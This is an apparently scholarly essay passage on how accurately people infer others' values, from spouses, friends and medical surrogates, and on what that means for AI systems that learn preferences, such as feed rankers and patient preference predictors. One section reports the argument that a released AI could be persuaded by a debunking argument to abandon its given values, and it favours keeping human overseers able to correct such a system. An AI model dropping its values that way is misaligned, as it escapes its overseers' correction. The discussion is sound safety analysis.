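A more serious worry is projection. Friends and spouses tend to resemble each other, so a wife who simply filled in her own values for her husband would agree with him fairly often. Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues (2024), in *Wishful Perceiving*, tested for this in six studies with 2,225 participants. Observers reported their own values and those of someone close to them, and that person reported on the same things. The test amounts to fitting an equation like

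$$\text{observer's rating} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{other's own report} + b_2 \times \text{observer's own value}$$

If observers saw only what was there, $b_2$ should be about zero. It was positive for spouses, romantic partners, parents, children and friends, and it was also positive when observers rated the other person's behavior. (A small positive $b_2$ can come from measurement error alone. If spouses' values correlate at 0.3 and the husband's report has a reliability of 0.7, a wife who saw his values perfectly would still show a $b_2$ of about 0.1.)

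Some evidence also suggested that the bias is stronger in better relationships. If so, the people who know the most about someone are also the most inclined to assume that person is like them. Like the belief in a good true self, the bias might help people get along even when it misleads them.

### Predicting a friend's day

Researchers can measure behavior without relying on anyone's report of it. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict their own everyday behavior and that of people they know well. The residents thought that people know themselves better on 24 of the 25 behaviors, all except laughing.

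Eighty students carried a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when. Assistants listened to about 300 usable recordings per student and noted what the student was doing, such as talking, watching television or arguing. The students had also rated how much they did each of 20 such activities compared with the average person, and up to three close friends, parents or partners had rated them too. The students' own ratings and those of the people close to them each had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recordings. For ratings by a single friend, the correlation was 0.23.

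The figure of 0.47 for values compares one questionnaire with another, while the 0.26 for behavior compares a questionnaire with recordings of what people did, so the difference doesn't show that people know their friends' values better than their habits. The comparable figure for behavior is the correlation between the students' own ratings and those of people close to them, which averaged 0.38. The students and the people close to them therefore agreed with each other better than either agreed with the recordings.

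Some of the agreement between the students and their friends probably comes from mistakes they shared, unless the ratings captured something that a microphone misses. If they shared no mistakes, four days of recordings would have to be such a poor sample of a student's habits that they correlated with those habits at only about $0.26/\sqrt{0.38} \approx 0.42$. Two recordings of the same student would then correlate at about 0.18, but Mehl's earlier work found that behavior recorded in this way is quite stable over four weeks. Values can't be recorded like this, so shared mistakes about them would be counted as accuracy.

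### Deciding for someone who no longer can

A person's broad values don't fully determine what they would want in a specific situation. Two people who both care about independence may want opposite things done for them if they are in a coma. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a spouse or another close relative, what the patient would have chosen. In ordinary life, people are rarely asked so directly to judge someone else's considered wishes.

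Researchers test surrogates with imaginary cases. A typical case describes a patient who has been in a coma for months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake up and needs a machine to breathe, and asks whether the doctor should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped. The real patient answers, and the surrogate separately predicts that answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed, and in several studies physicians did worse than surrogates.

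Surrogates can reach 68 percent accuracy without knowing anything about the patient in question. If 80 percent of patients want a treatment and 80 percent of surrogates say yes regardless of the patient, they match in 68 percent of cases, by the same calculation as for projection. People who know only what most people want can do quite well on such a test.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

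$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs who agree, and $p_e$ is the share who would agree if surrogates gave each answer just as often but regardless of their own patient's answer. Kappa is 1 when every pair agrees and 0 when $p_o$ equals $p_e$.

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, give enough detail to work it out. They interviewed 200 patients in an emergency department in Michigan about what they would want if they had a stroke, and then put the same questions to the person each patient had named as surrogate. One question was whether the patient would want a procedure to remove the clot instead of the standard clot-dissolving drug. Nineteen patients wanted the procedure and 11 surrogates chose it, but only two of these choices came from the same pair. Since 172 pairs agreed on the drug, $p_o$ is 0.87.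 The expected agreement is

$$p_e = 0.095 \times 0.055 + 0.905 \times 0.945 \approx 0.860$$

and kappa is therefore only about 0.07. Had every surrogate simply said "the drug", 90.5 percent would have been right.

| Choice | Pairs who agree | If every surrogate gave the patients' majority answer | Kappa | Surrogates' average certainty (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 | 8.4 |
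| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 | 8.0 |
| Drug or a trial with equal odds of each treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 | 7.8 |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients toward the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 | 7.5 |

Across the four questions, 76.5 percent of answers matched, yet on each question the surrogates did worse than a rule that ignores the individual patient. (The rule has the advantage of hindsight, although few people would have needed it to guess that most patients prefer the drug to no treatment.)

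Bryant and colleagues warn against taking these kappas at face value. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa can be close to zero even though agreement is very high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. They also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such cases and comes to 0.96, 0.87, 0.63 and −0.01. A doctor who needs to treat a stroke within the hour wants to know how often the surrogate's answer will match the patient's, and 96 percent is reassuring regardless of how the surrogate reached that answer. Kappa is the better guide to whether surrogates can tell one patient from another, but it is imprecise here because only five patients refused the drug in the first scenario, and a couple of lucky guesses would have changed it a lot.

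The last scenario avoids the paradox because patients were fairly evenly split, and surrogates did no better than chance on it by any measure. But the trial was hard to explain and the interviewers did not accept "undecided" as an answer, so some patients may have had no settled wish.

Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison using scenarios from the review. Their rule was based on opinion polls and was a forerunner of today's proposals for AI that predicts patients' wishes. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases. Surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. The surrogates may still have known things that the rule didn't capture, since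 the two could have been right about different patients. If so, the surrogates' other errors cancelled out the accuracy they gained from that knowledge.

### How well couples think they know each other

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over what mattered to their partners for the last months of life, and compared their answers with the partners' own. Respondents judged how important eleven matters, such as being free of pain or not dying alone, were to their partners, on a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". They also predicted their partners' choices on three medical questions.

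The share of exactly right answers ranged from 35 to 81 percent across the questions. On average, respondents predicted their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the eleven matters, and correctly predicted whether the partner considered the matter important or unimportant on 8.6. They did worst on how much it mattered to their partner to choose where to die, with 42 percent wrong even about whether it was important. They did best on whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if there were no hope of recovering mental capacity. About 81 percent predicted their partner's answer correctly, and about 10 percent said they had no idea. Among those who gave an answer, some 91 percent were right. They would have done better by assuming that their partner would refuse, since nearly 95 percent of participants would.

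More than 80 percent said that they knew their partner's wishes "rather well" or "very well", and this confidence had some basis. Compared with those who said they knew little, those who chose "very well" got on average 0.66 more of the eleven matters exactly right, and 0.52 more of the three medical questions. The difference is large enough to matter on the medical questions but small on the broader matters, where those who said "rather well" did not do detectably better than those who said they knew little. Some couples may also have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case their true accuracy is lower than measured.

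The surrogates in Michigan were also far from calibrated, though they had some sense of which questions were harder. As the questions got harder, their average certainty fell from 8.4 to 7.5 out of 10, while their accuracy fell from 96 to 49 percent.

### Whether talking about it helps

Shalowitz and colleagues' review found that discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. The evidence is more mixed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, in which Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) collected 26 studies of how well surrogates know patients' wishes and values, most with scenarios involving dementia. Surrogates' median accuracy was 71 percent, and in about half of the studies that reported a percentage, it was between 64 and 75 percent.

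The best evidence that talking helps comes from a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs by Sulmasy and colleagues. When the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high, which would raise an accuracy of 60 percent to about 74 percent. But Moorman's two analyses of 2,750 pairs, in 2008 and 2009, found that surrogates who had talked with the patient were less often unsure but made no fewer errors. These studies compared people who had chosen to talk with people who hadn't, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. In the 1998 study, for example, surrogates also predicted more accurately if they or the patient had finished high school.

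Experiments avoid this problem, but those in the review are small. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. In another, with 14 pairs, some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, while the others only heard a description. All eight who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. Eight surrogates are too few to prove much, and the patients had only three kinds of care to choose from. If the video led nearly everyone to want the same kind, the surrogates could have been right without learning anything about their own relative.

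Past conversations may raise surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that surrogates draw on past conversations with their partners, which make them feel that they are deciding rightly. But confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 percent of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and surrogates' confidence had little relation to whether they agreed.

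Surrogates may sometimes choose differently from the patient even when they know what the patient wants. The surrogates in the mixed methods study believed that they should follow their partner's wishes, but they could not entirely set their own aside. In another study, 78 percent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A daughter who knows that her father would refuse a ventilator may ask for it anyway because she can't bear to let him die.

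Families of people with dementia also seem to know what matters to their relatives better than how much it matters. In a 2009 study of 267 pairs of carers and people with dementia, carers generally knew which values were important to the person they looked after, but underestimated the importance of 16 out of 24. Choosing between treatments often depends on how strongly the person holds each value. Paul may know that his wife Ruth hates being a burden and wants to see her grandchildren grow up, but not know which she would put first. A conversation is likely to help most if they discuss that choice and Ruth has made up her mind.

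### Errors without an error rate

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this sort of evidence. In *Mind Misreading*, Spaulding argues that people are much worse at reading minds than they think. Even when they try hard to be accurate, they may be tired or distracted, apply the wrong model to a situation, or interpret it in a way that suits them. When they want a quick answer, they project their own views onto people who seem similar to them and apply stereotypes to people who don't. They rarely discover their mistakes, so they remain confident.

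Westra, in *When is mindreading accurate?*, replies to a later book in which Spaulding develops this view. A list of biases doesn't show how often people go wrong, just as a list of optical illusions doesn't show that eyesight is unreliable. Many of the shortcuts on Spaulding's list may work well most of the time. Someone who believes today is Tuesday and assumes everyone else does too will almost never be wrong. Westra also distinguishes accuracy from precision. "It will rain in July" is more likely to be true than "it will rain on the morning of July 3", but less useful for planning a wedding. Projection and stereotypes may give judgments that are mostly true but rather vague.

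The Swiss couples fit this description well, since they were right about the direction of their partners' wishes far more often than about the exact answer. Projection is harder to defend for values than for the day of the week, because when Ben or Clara needs to know what Ana in particular endorses, the question is often one on which people differ. The comparison with eyesight has another weakness. We know that vision is mostly reliable because we can check it by touch or with a ruler, but we have no similar way to check our judgments of other people's values.

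Westra agrees that we lack a way to measure how accurate mindreading is, and thinks this defeats both sides. Many popular tests of mindreading don't measure accuracy in real life. The test with Sally's marble shows whether a child has the concept of a false belief, and a test in which people match words to photographs of eyes shows whether they can classify expressions. Research on "empathic accuracy" comes closest. Experimenters film someone in conversation, play back the film and ask what the person was thinking at various moments. An observer then watches the film and guesses the person's thoughts, and judges rate how similar the guesses are to the person's own account. (In one such study, observers with stronger stereotypes were sometimes more accurate, much as a rule based on opinion polls can predict a person's wishes as well as their spouse can.) But the method assumes that the person's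 own account is correct. Westra concludes that nobody can say whether mindreading is accurate in general.

This conclusion is too strong in one respect. High agreement might come from shared mistakes, but if Paul says that dying at home matters greatly to Ruth, and Ruth says that it doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. When 42 percent of Swiss respondents disagreed with their partner about the direction of the partner's preference on where to die, one or the other was therefore often wrong. The figure doesn't show which one, and the natural assumption that it was the observer isn't always correct.

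### Mindreading turned inward

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge casts doubt on this assumption. He holds that people know their own beliefs, decisions and values in much the same way as they know other people's. On this view, Ruth can observe her feelings, mental images and inner speech, but she has no more direct access to her values than Paul does. She infers them from what she notices in herself, what she does and her circumstances, using the same capacity she uses to infer his. Because this happens quickly and without effort, it seems to her that she simply sees what she values. Armstrong's sketch has the same structure, since K confirms H's estimate by applying the same sort of module inward.

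Some of the best-known evidence that people misread themselves comes from experiments on choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People missed most of the switches and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected moments before, sometimes pointing to features that only that face had. In a later experiment, Hall and Johansson secretly reversed statements in a survey of moral opinions, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

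The reasons people gave in these experiments can't have been reports of what had moved them. They were plausible explanations of a choice that people took to be theirs, as Carruthers's theory would lead us to expect. But the experiments show less about how well people know what they value. Someone who doesn't care much which of two strangers is prettier may forget which one she chose and still know very well that she wants to quit smoking.

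Other evidence suggests that people have no great advantage in judging themselves over those who know them well. Vazire and Mehl found that people and those who knew them were equally accurate about the person's daily behavior. They also describe a laboratory study in which acquaintances' reports correlated at 0.44 with how people behaved, against 0.28 for people's own reports. In another study, spouses' judgments of heart patients' ability to cope with their illness helped predict who would survive the next four years, even after the researchers controlled for the patients' own judgments.

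What does it show, then, if Ana agrees with Clara about what Ana values? Suppose that each of them is right about 80 percent of yes-or-no questions on Ana's values. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 94\%$$

Now suppose that on three quarters of the questions they rely on the same memories and the same ideas about what people are like, so that they always reach the same verdict, which is right 80 percent of the time. On the remaining quarter their errors are independent. Then the chance is

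$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.64}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.68} = \frac{0.76}{0.92} \approx 83\%$$

Ana's agreement raises the probability that Clara is right from 80 percent to only 83, and by less if Clara suggested the answer first and Ana went along with it.

Spaulding gives an example in which agreement between the judge and the person judged is no evidence that the judgment is accurate. A man thinks he is blind to race but holds many racist attitudes. He meets someone much like himself and, by projection, credits him with a belief in equality. The two men are indeed alike, but he is wrong about what they both believe. Spaulding doesn't say whether the second man would agree with this judgment, but presumably he would.

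However, what people endorse differs from what they are like in an important way. Ana can be wrong about how much she talks, even after thinking about it, but whether she endorses saving depends on her own reflection. A conclusion she reached by reflecting would therefore be much more than one observer's opinion. Most questionnaires record people's immediate answers, so a better measure would give them a reason to think again.

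### Choices that people revise

Economists have developed one. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied whether people who break the rules of rational choice do so on purpose. One of these rules is transitivity, which Ida could use to fill gaps in Jon's ranking. Participants first saw six such rules, with colored circles standing for the options, and said whether they wanted each one to make choices for them. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them where their choices conflicted with rules they had picked. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave things as they were. Their decisions at every stage could affect how much money they received.

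Participants wanted to follow the rules about 85 percent of the time. They wanted to follow deliberately silly rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters offered. But those who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

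The first choice shows something like an act-guiding want, and the revision comes closer to an endorsed value. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) uses a similar procedure with hypothetical choices to measure attitudes to risk, because first choices may reflect mistakes. The people who left the conflict unresolved may not yet endorse either side, and the same may be true of Nora if her verdict changed from one quiet Sunday to the next.

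Recent work shows that the results depend heavily on the rule and on how researchers present it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the original data rule by rule. For just two of the six rules, people were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its silly opposite. One was transitivity, and the other was that if you choose A from A, B and C, you should still choose A when C is no longer available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the second effect, though it was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't recognize violations of the other rules, even when looking at them, because those rules are harder to grasp.

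Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the silly rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better than they are. They also let people reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and used lotteries where people might have a reason to break one. In one pair, both lotteries pay €30 with a probability of 20 percent, but the first pays €9 slightly more often than the second and nothing slightly less often. Most economists accept a rule under which everyone should choose the first. However, the same random draw decides both lotteries, and in one case in five the first pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who dreads regretting their choice in that case may prefer the second and not consider it a mistake. Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly,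 about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

A revised choice is therefore better evidence of endorsement than a first choice, but what people revise depends partly on what the experimenter shows them. As Velleman's worry about vivid facts suggests, the same person may reach different conclusions depending on whether a display makes the regret or the rule easier to see. It would help to use both displays and count only the conclusions that hold under both. Choosing in a lottery for €30 is also different from deciding whether to spend one's last months on a ventilator, so the findings may not carry over.

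None of these experiments asked anyone who knew the participants to predict what they would revise, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried this. A researcher could test it without much difficulty by showing Ruth conflicting answers she has given about her medical care and letting her change them. Paul would predict her first answers and, separately, her revised ones. Even if he predicted every first answer correctly, he could be wrong about which ones she would stand by. In the lottery experiment, participants changed their minds in about half of the conflicts. To show that he was using knowledge of Ruth and not just of people in general, Paul would also have to predict her revisions better than a stranger who had seen the same answers.

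## What human-like assumptions justify in an AI that learns preferences

Paul could ask Ruth which of her answers she stands by, but an AI system that learns preferences often has to start from records of what people did. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's behavior and works out which goals would explain it. This approach is attractive, Dale and Saad explain in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), because a system that knows a person's goals may pursue them better than the person does, whereas a system that only imitates people cannot outdo them. But any behavior is consistent with any goals unless the system also assumes something about how people turn goals into actions. The most natural assumptions to borrow are the ones people use to infer each other's goals.

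Suppose engineers manage this perfectly. Nora's household assistant starts from exactly the prior of a sensible friend, and its predictions are excellent. How far should anyone trust what it infers about her wants and values?

### What good predictions support

The assistant forecasts that Nora will want more cigarettes by Thursday. Its track record is a good reason to believe this, because if a want guides her actions, a mistake about it shows up in what she does within the week. The record also supports forecasts of what she will say she endorses, since speech is behavior too and anyone can check by asking her. But these forecasts only predict what she will say, whether or not she means it.

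How far the record supports trusting the assistant about her endorsed values depends on what it contains. If it consists of ten thousand grocery orders, a near-perfect score is almost no evidence of whether she stands by quitting. The score is stronger evidence if the record includes occasions when endorsement made a difference, such as the offer of a free course at the clinic. Engineers have an advantage over natural selection because they can choose what to test. They could collect thousands of cases in which people reconsidered a decision, and score the assistant only on whether it predicted what they would stand by. A good result would be equally good reason to trust the assistant even if nothing about its prior were human.

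The record supports very few conclusions about idealized values, because no test can show what a person would want if they knew everything. More limited inferences can be tested. For example, the assistant may detect that the milk has spoiled and infer that Nora wouldn't want it in her coffee, and her expression when she smells the carton will confirm this.

Mistakes about endorsed values also do more harm when a machine acts on them. Ben and Clara could disagree about Ana for fifty years without either of them suffering for it. Now suppose that Ana's bank gives her an assistant that can block payments to gambling sites. Blocking is worth $b$ to her if she endorses saving ($H_2$), and it costs her $c$ if she is content to gamble. The assistant should block the payments when

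$$P(H_2) > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the threshold is one half. An assistant with Ben's prior of 0.1 never blocks and one with Clara's prior of 0.9 always does, however many ordinary evenings pass. The bank's choice between them will therefore affect Ana's life.

### Accuracy and acceptance

Someone who defends a human-like prior may mean that the conclusions it leads to are mostly true, or only that people accept them. Armstrong describes conversations in which he says nobody can deduce B without assuming A, and the other person replies that A is obviously true. He thinks they hardly disagree, because he will assume A too. He chooses to accept A because it agrees with our intuitions, while the other person thinks those intuitions show that A is true.

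The difference determines which findings should worry engineers. If they say the assistant is accurate, they should worry when people reflect on the values it attributed to them and abandon those values, even if every customer was satisfied. Complaints should worry them if they say only that people accept its verdicts, even when the complaints come from customers whose values it identified correctly.

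Acceptance is also much easier to get. If an app told all its users that they were loyal friends who worked too hard, few would object. Acceptance still matters in its own right, because people have a claim to decide what a machine does on their behalf. Nora can permit the assistant to throw out her cigarettes, and that may be reason enough to do it, but her permission doesn't make its interpretation of her true.

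### The clickbait detector

Human judgments can enter a system without anyone deciding to put them there. In Armstrong's example, programmers building a clickbait detector collect headlines they consider clickbait, train a neural network on them and adjust the settings until the classification looks decent. By clickbait they mean articles that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. Click logs can show whether people click, but no comparable record shows what they would really want to read, so the programmers rely on the same sense they use to judge their friends.

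Suppose that their labels match what readers would say on reflection for 80 percent of headlines, and that the trained detector matches the labels for 95 percent. If the detector's errors are independent of the programmers', it agrees with the readers on

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 77\%$$

of headlines. The team will announce 95 percent, because it tests the detector on headlines that the same people labeled. Labeling more headlines in the same way would make the 95 more precise without revealing the 77.

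Programmers make further judgments when they tune the system. Suppose a strict setting flags stories about celebrity divorces, a lenient one lets them through, and both do equally well on the labeled headlines. A programmer who finds such stories worthless will see the lenient setting as a bug. As Armstrong points out, the programmer who fixes it adds a judgment about readers to the system, even though the work feels like debugging.

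He doesn't object to this where people's judgments agree, and he advises programmers to check whether they do. The experiments on the true self suggest where judgments might differ. A liberal team and a conservative team might label miracle diets the same way but disagree about an angry article on immigration, with each team sure that its readers, deep down, want something better.

### Unfamiliar situations

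Armstrong also expects such systems to generalize badly. The detector learns from what a few people thought about a particular set of headlines, and their judgment is valid only in typical situations.

Suppose that writers stop using the phrase "You won't believe", which the clickbait detector had relied on. The detector misses the new headlines, but the programmers recognize them at once and can retrain it with new labels. Now suppose that an AI writes a separate story for each reader every morning, fitted to that reader's worries and pleasures, and that many readers call it the best part of their day. The programmers can't reliably judge whether readers would really want these stories, because they have never known anyone who lived with such a thing for ten years. Labeling more stories doesn't help, because the labels are only as reliable as the programmers' judgment.

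Reaching that point may not take new technology. Armstrong thinks seventh-century China is further from the typical than the universe of *Star Trek*, because its people thought about hierarchy and good behavior in ways that would seem very alien to us. A powerful AI can also produce unfamiliar situations faster than people can learn to judge them.

### Debunking values and debunking judgments about them

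All this assumes that an AI should serve the values people have. Dale and Saad ask what follows if evolution has discredited some of those values. They consider debunking arguments of the form Kahane described: natural selection shaped our values without tracking what is really valuable, so we aren't justified in holding them.

If a debunking argument succeeded against all our values, engineers would have nothing to align an AI with. More modest arguments target particular values, such as the wish for retribution or favoritism toward our own species, and engineers who accept them should leave those values out or give them less weight. Dale and Saad don't claim that the arguments are sound, but even a doubtful argument can lower our confidence in a value, and a bad one might persuade an AI. A system that behaved well in training could encounter a debunking argument after its release and drop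 the values its makers gave it. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, since their premises are scattered through any large body of text, and a system that noticed the omission might infer that its makers were hiding something.

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem, because a system that has learned the right values from behavior can still abandon them later. Engineers could train it on examples of people responding well to debunking arguments, but experts respond in conflicting ways, and nobody has a large, uncontroversial collection of examples. Dale and Saad would rather make sure human overseers can correct the system. They would also prefer that it change its values too little than too much, because overseers can correct for a missed change later, while a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

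Debunkers ask whether people are justified in holding their values, which is a separate question from whether observers know what those values are. Suppose a man robbed Ana, and on reflection she wants him to suffer for it. If debunkers are right about retribution, her value is unjustified, but Clara is still correct when she reports that Ana holds it. Ben thinks Ana has forgiven the man, so he attributes a more defensible value to her, but he is mistaken. An AI that shared Clara's view would serve a value Ana perhaps ought to give up, and moral philosophy might help with that. If the AI shared Ben's view instead, it would need better evidence about Ana, because it would be serving a value she doesn't have.

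Dale and Saad remark that aligning an AI with human preferences seems more straightforward than aligning it with moral ideals, because social scientists have well-established ways to measure preferences. They warn that this doesn't make preferences the right target. Doubts about value attributions suggest that preferences are also harder to measure than they seem, at least if the target is what people endorse.

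Debunking someone's values can also change what an observer should say about those values. Full information about Ana would include the evolutionary history of her wish for revenge. If learning that history would make her give up the wish, it isn't among her idealized values. To judge her idealized values, an AI would have to predict how she would respond to an argument that philosophers still disagree about.

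### What people react to and what they ask for

Social media companies already run preference learners at enormous scale, with much cruder assumptions than a friend would make. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in the United States, and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one.

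Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. But judged by what users said they wanted, it was only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological feed, and its political posts were 0.18 standard deviations worse. Those political posts also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's posts, about twenty in all, by the user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A quick answer about a single post doesn't show whether people would endorse a feed like that or be embarrassed to see it described. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without such attacks. This greatly reduced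 hostility without showing users more posts from their own side, but the researchers were now adding a preference of their own, much as the programmers of the clickbait detector do.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in people's feeds with their general values. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the fall of 2024, asked them about 19 basic values, and had a language model rate how strongly posts expressed each one. The values in posts from accounts that people followed matched their own moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted within those posts correlated slightly negatively with their own, at −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication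 it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, and the ranking treats their replies as a sign that they want more such posts, it will show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their individual engagement data cover only 149 people.

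Neither study tests a human-like prior. A friend who saw Nora send a furious reply at midnight would not conclude that she wanted ten more posts like the one that provoked it. To that extent, the results show what can go wrong when engineers leave out what people know about each other. They also show that a system can predict reactions well enough to hold people's attention and still serve their stated wishes poorly.

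Users didn't fully notice the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues also compared people's values with the values they *thought* the feed promoted. Those correlations were positive, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats, so people believed the feed suited them better than it did. This matters when someone defends a system on the ground that its users accept it, because those users may overestimate how well it suits them.

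### Predicting a patient's wishes

In medicine, researchers can compare a predictor of patients' wishes directly with the people who would otherwise decide for them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of such a predictor to 2007 and to a formal proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their treatment wishes, find which characteristics go with which wishes, and use those patterns to estimate what an unconscious patient would have chosen.

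Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built such a predictor from the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people, who were asked whether they would want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another added information of the kind found in medical records, and a third added personal values and attitudes. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, and the best was right 70.6 percent of the time. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, reports that the partners were right about 58 percent of the time and that facts such as age and sex contributed more to the predictions than stated values.

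Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analyzed answers from 1,469 people in the Swiss part of the same survey program and found that 65.2 percent wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among Starke's participants, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The best model would then have made roughly a sixth fewer errors than this simple rule, which is an improvement but still falls well short of describing the individual patient.

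The predictions were judged against each person's answer to a hypothetical question. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why researchers can seldom do better. An incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction and may die before they can. A patient who recovers may have changed so much that their answer isn't evidence of what they wanted before. Earp and colleagues therefore defend hypothetical choices as a fair way to compare predictors with surrogates, though not as proof of what a given patient would have wanted.

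Many of those answers rest on a mistake about the odds of survival. A 70-year-old in Switzerland whose heart stops outside a hospital has less than an 8 percent chance of surviving resuscitation and leaving the hospital alive. Only 9.3 percent of the people in Meier and Vilpert's study correctly put the chance at 25 percent or less. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, health and other differences. A predictor that matched everyone's answers would reproduce the mistake, so it would often be wrong about what people would want if they knew the odds.

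*Patient preference predictors revisited* raises the worry that such models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, which is similar to Armstrong's worry about unfamiliar situations. An answer Ruth gave on a questionnaire at her kitchen table may be a poor guide to what she would want in intensive care with a brain injury.

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor of the patient's preferences if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates also wanted to control how the prediction was used in the decision, whereas patients tend to think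 their own preferences should govern this. Anyone who defends predictors on the grounds that people accept them therefore has to specify whose acceptance counts.

### Why keep the human-like prior

Borrowed assumptions give little support to claims about endorsed values, but engineers have no neutral starting point to use instead. Behavior and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to identify a sensible reading of what someone wants, so engineers who leave out human assumptions have to add others. The designers of feeds in effect assumed that people want whatever they react to, which few of us would assume about a friend.

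A reader of Armstrong's argument defended rough assumptions by comparing values to computer files. Someone who simulated a computer particle by particle would never need the idea of a file, and could use Armstrong's method to "prove" that computers contain none. Yet a loose assumption, such as that files are what you see when you open the file viewer, is enough to give a useful notion of them. The reader suggested a similarly loose assumption for values, that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done.

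That is enough to exclude the reversed reading of Alice, in which she wants to avoid the café. The better reason to exclude it is that nobody, including Alice, would accept it as an account of what she wants, and general agreement seems an adequate defense when no one disputes the point.

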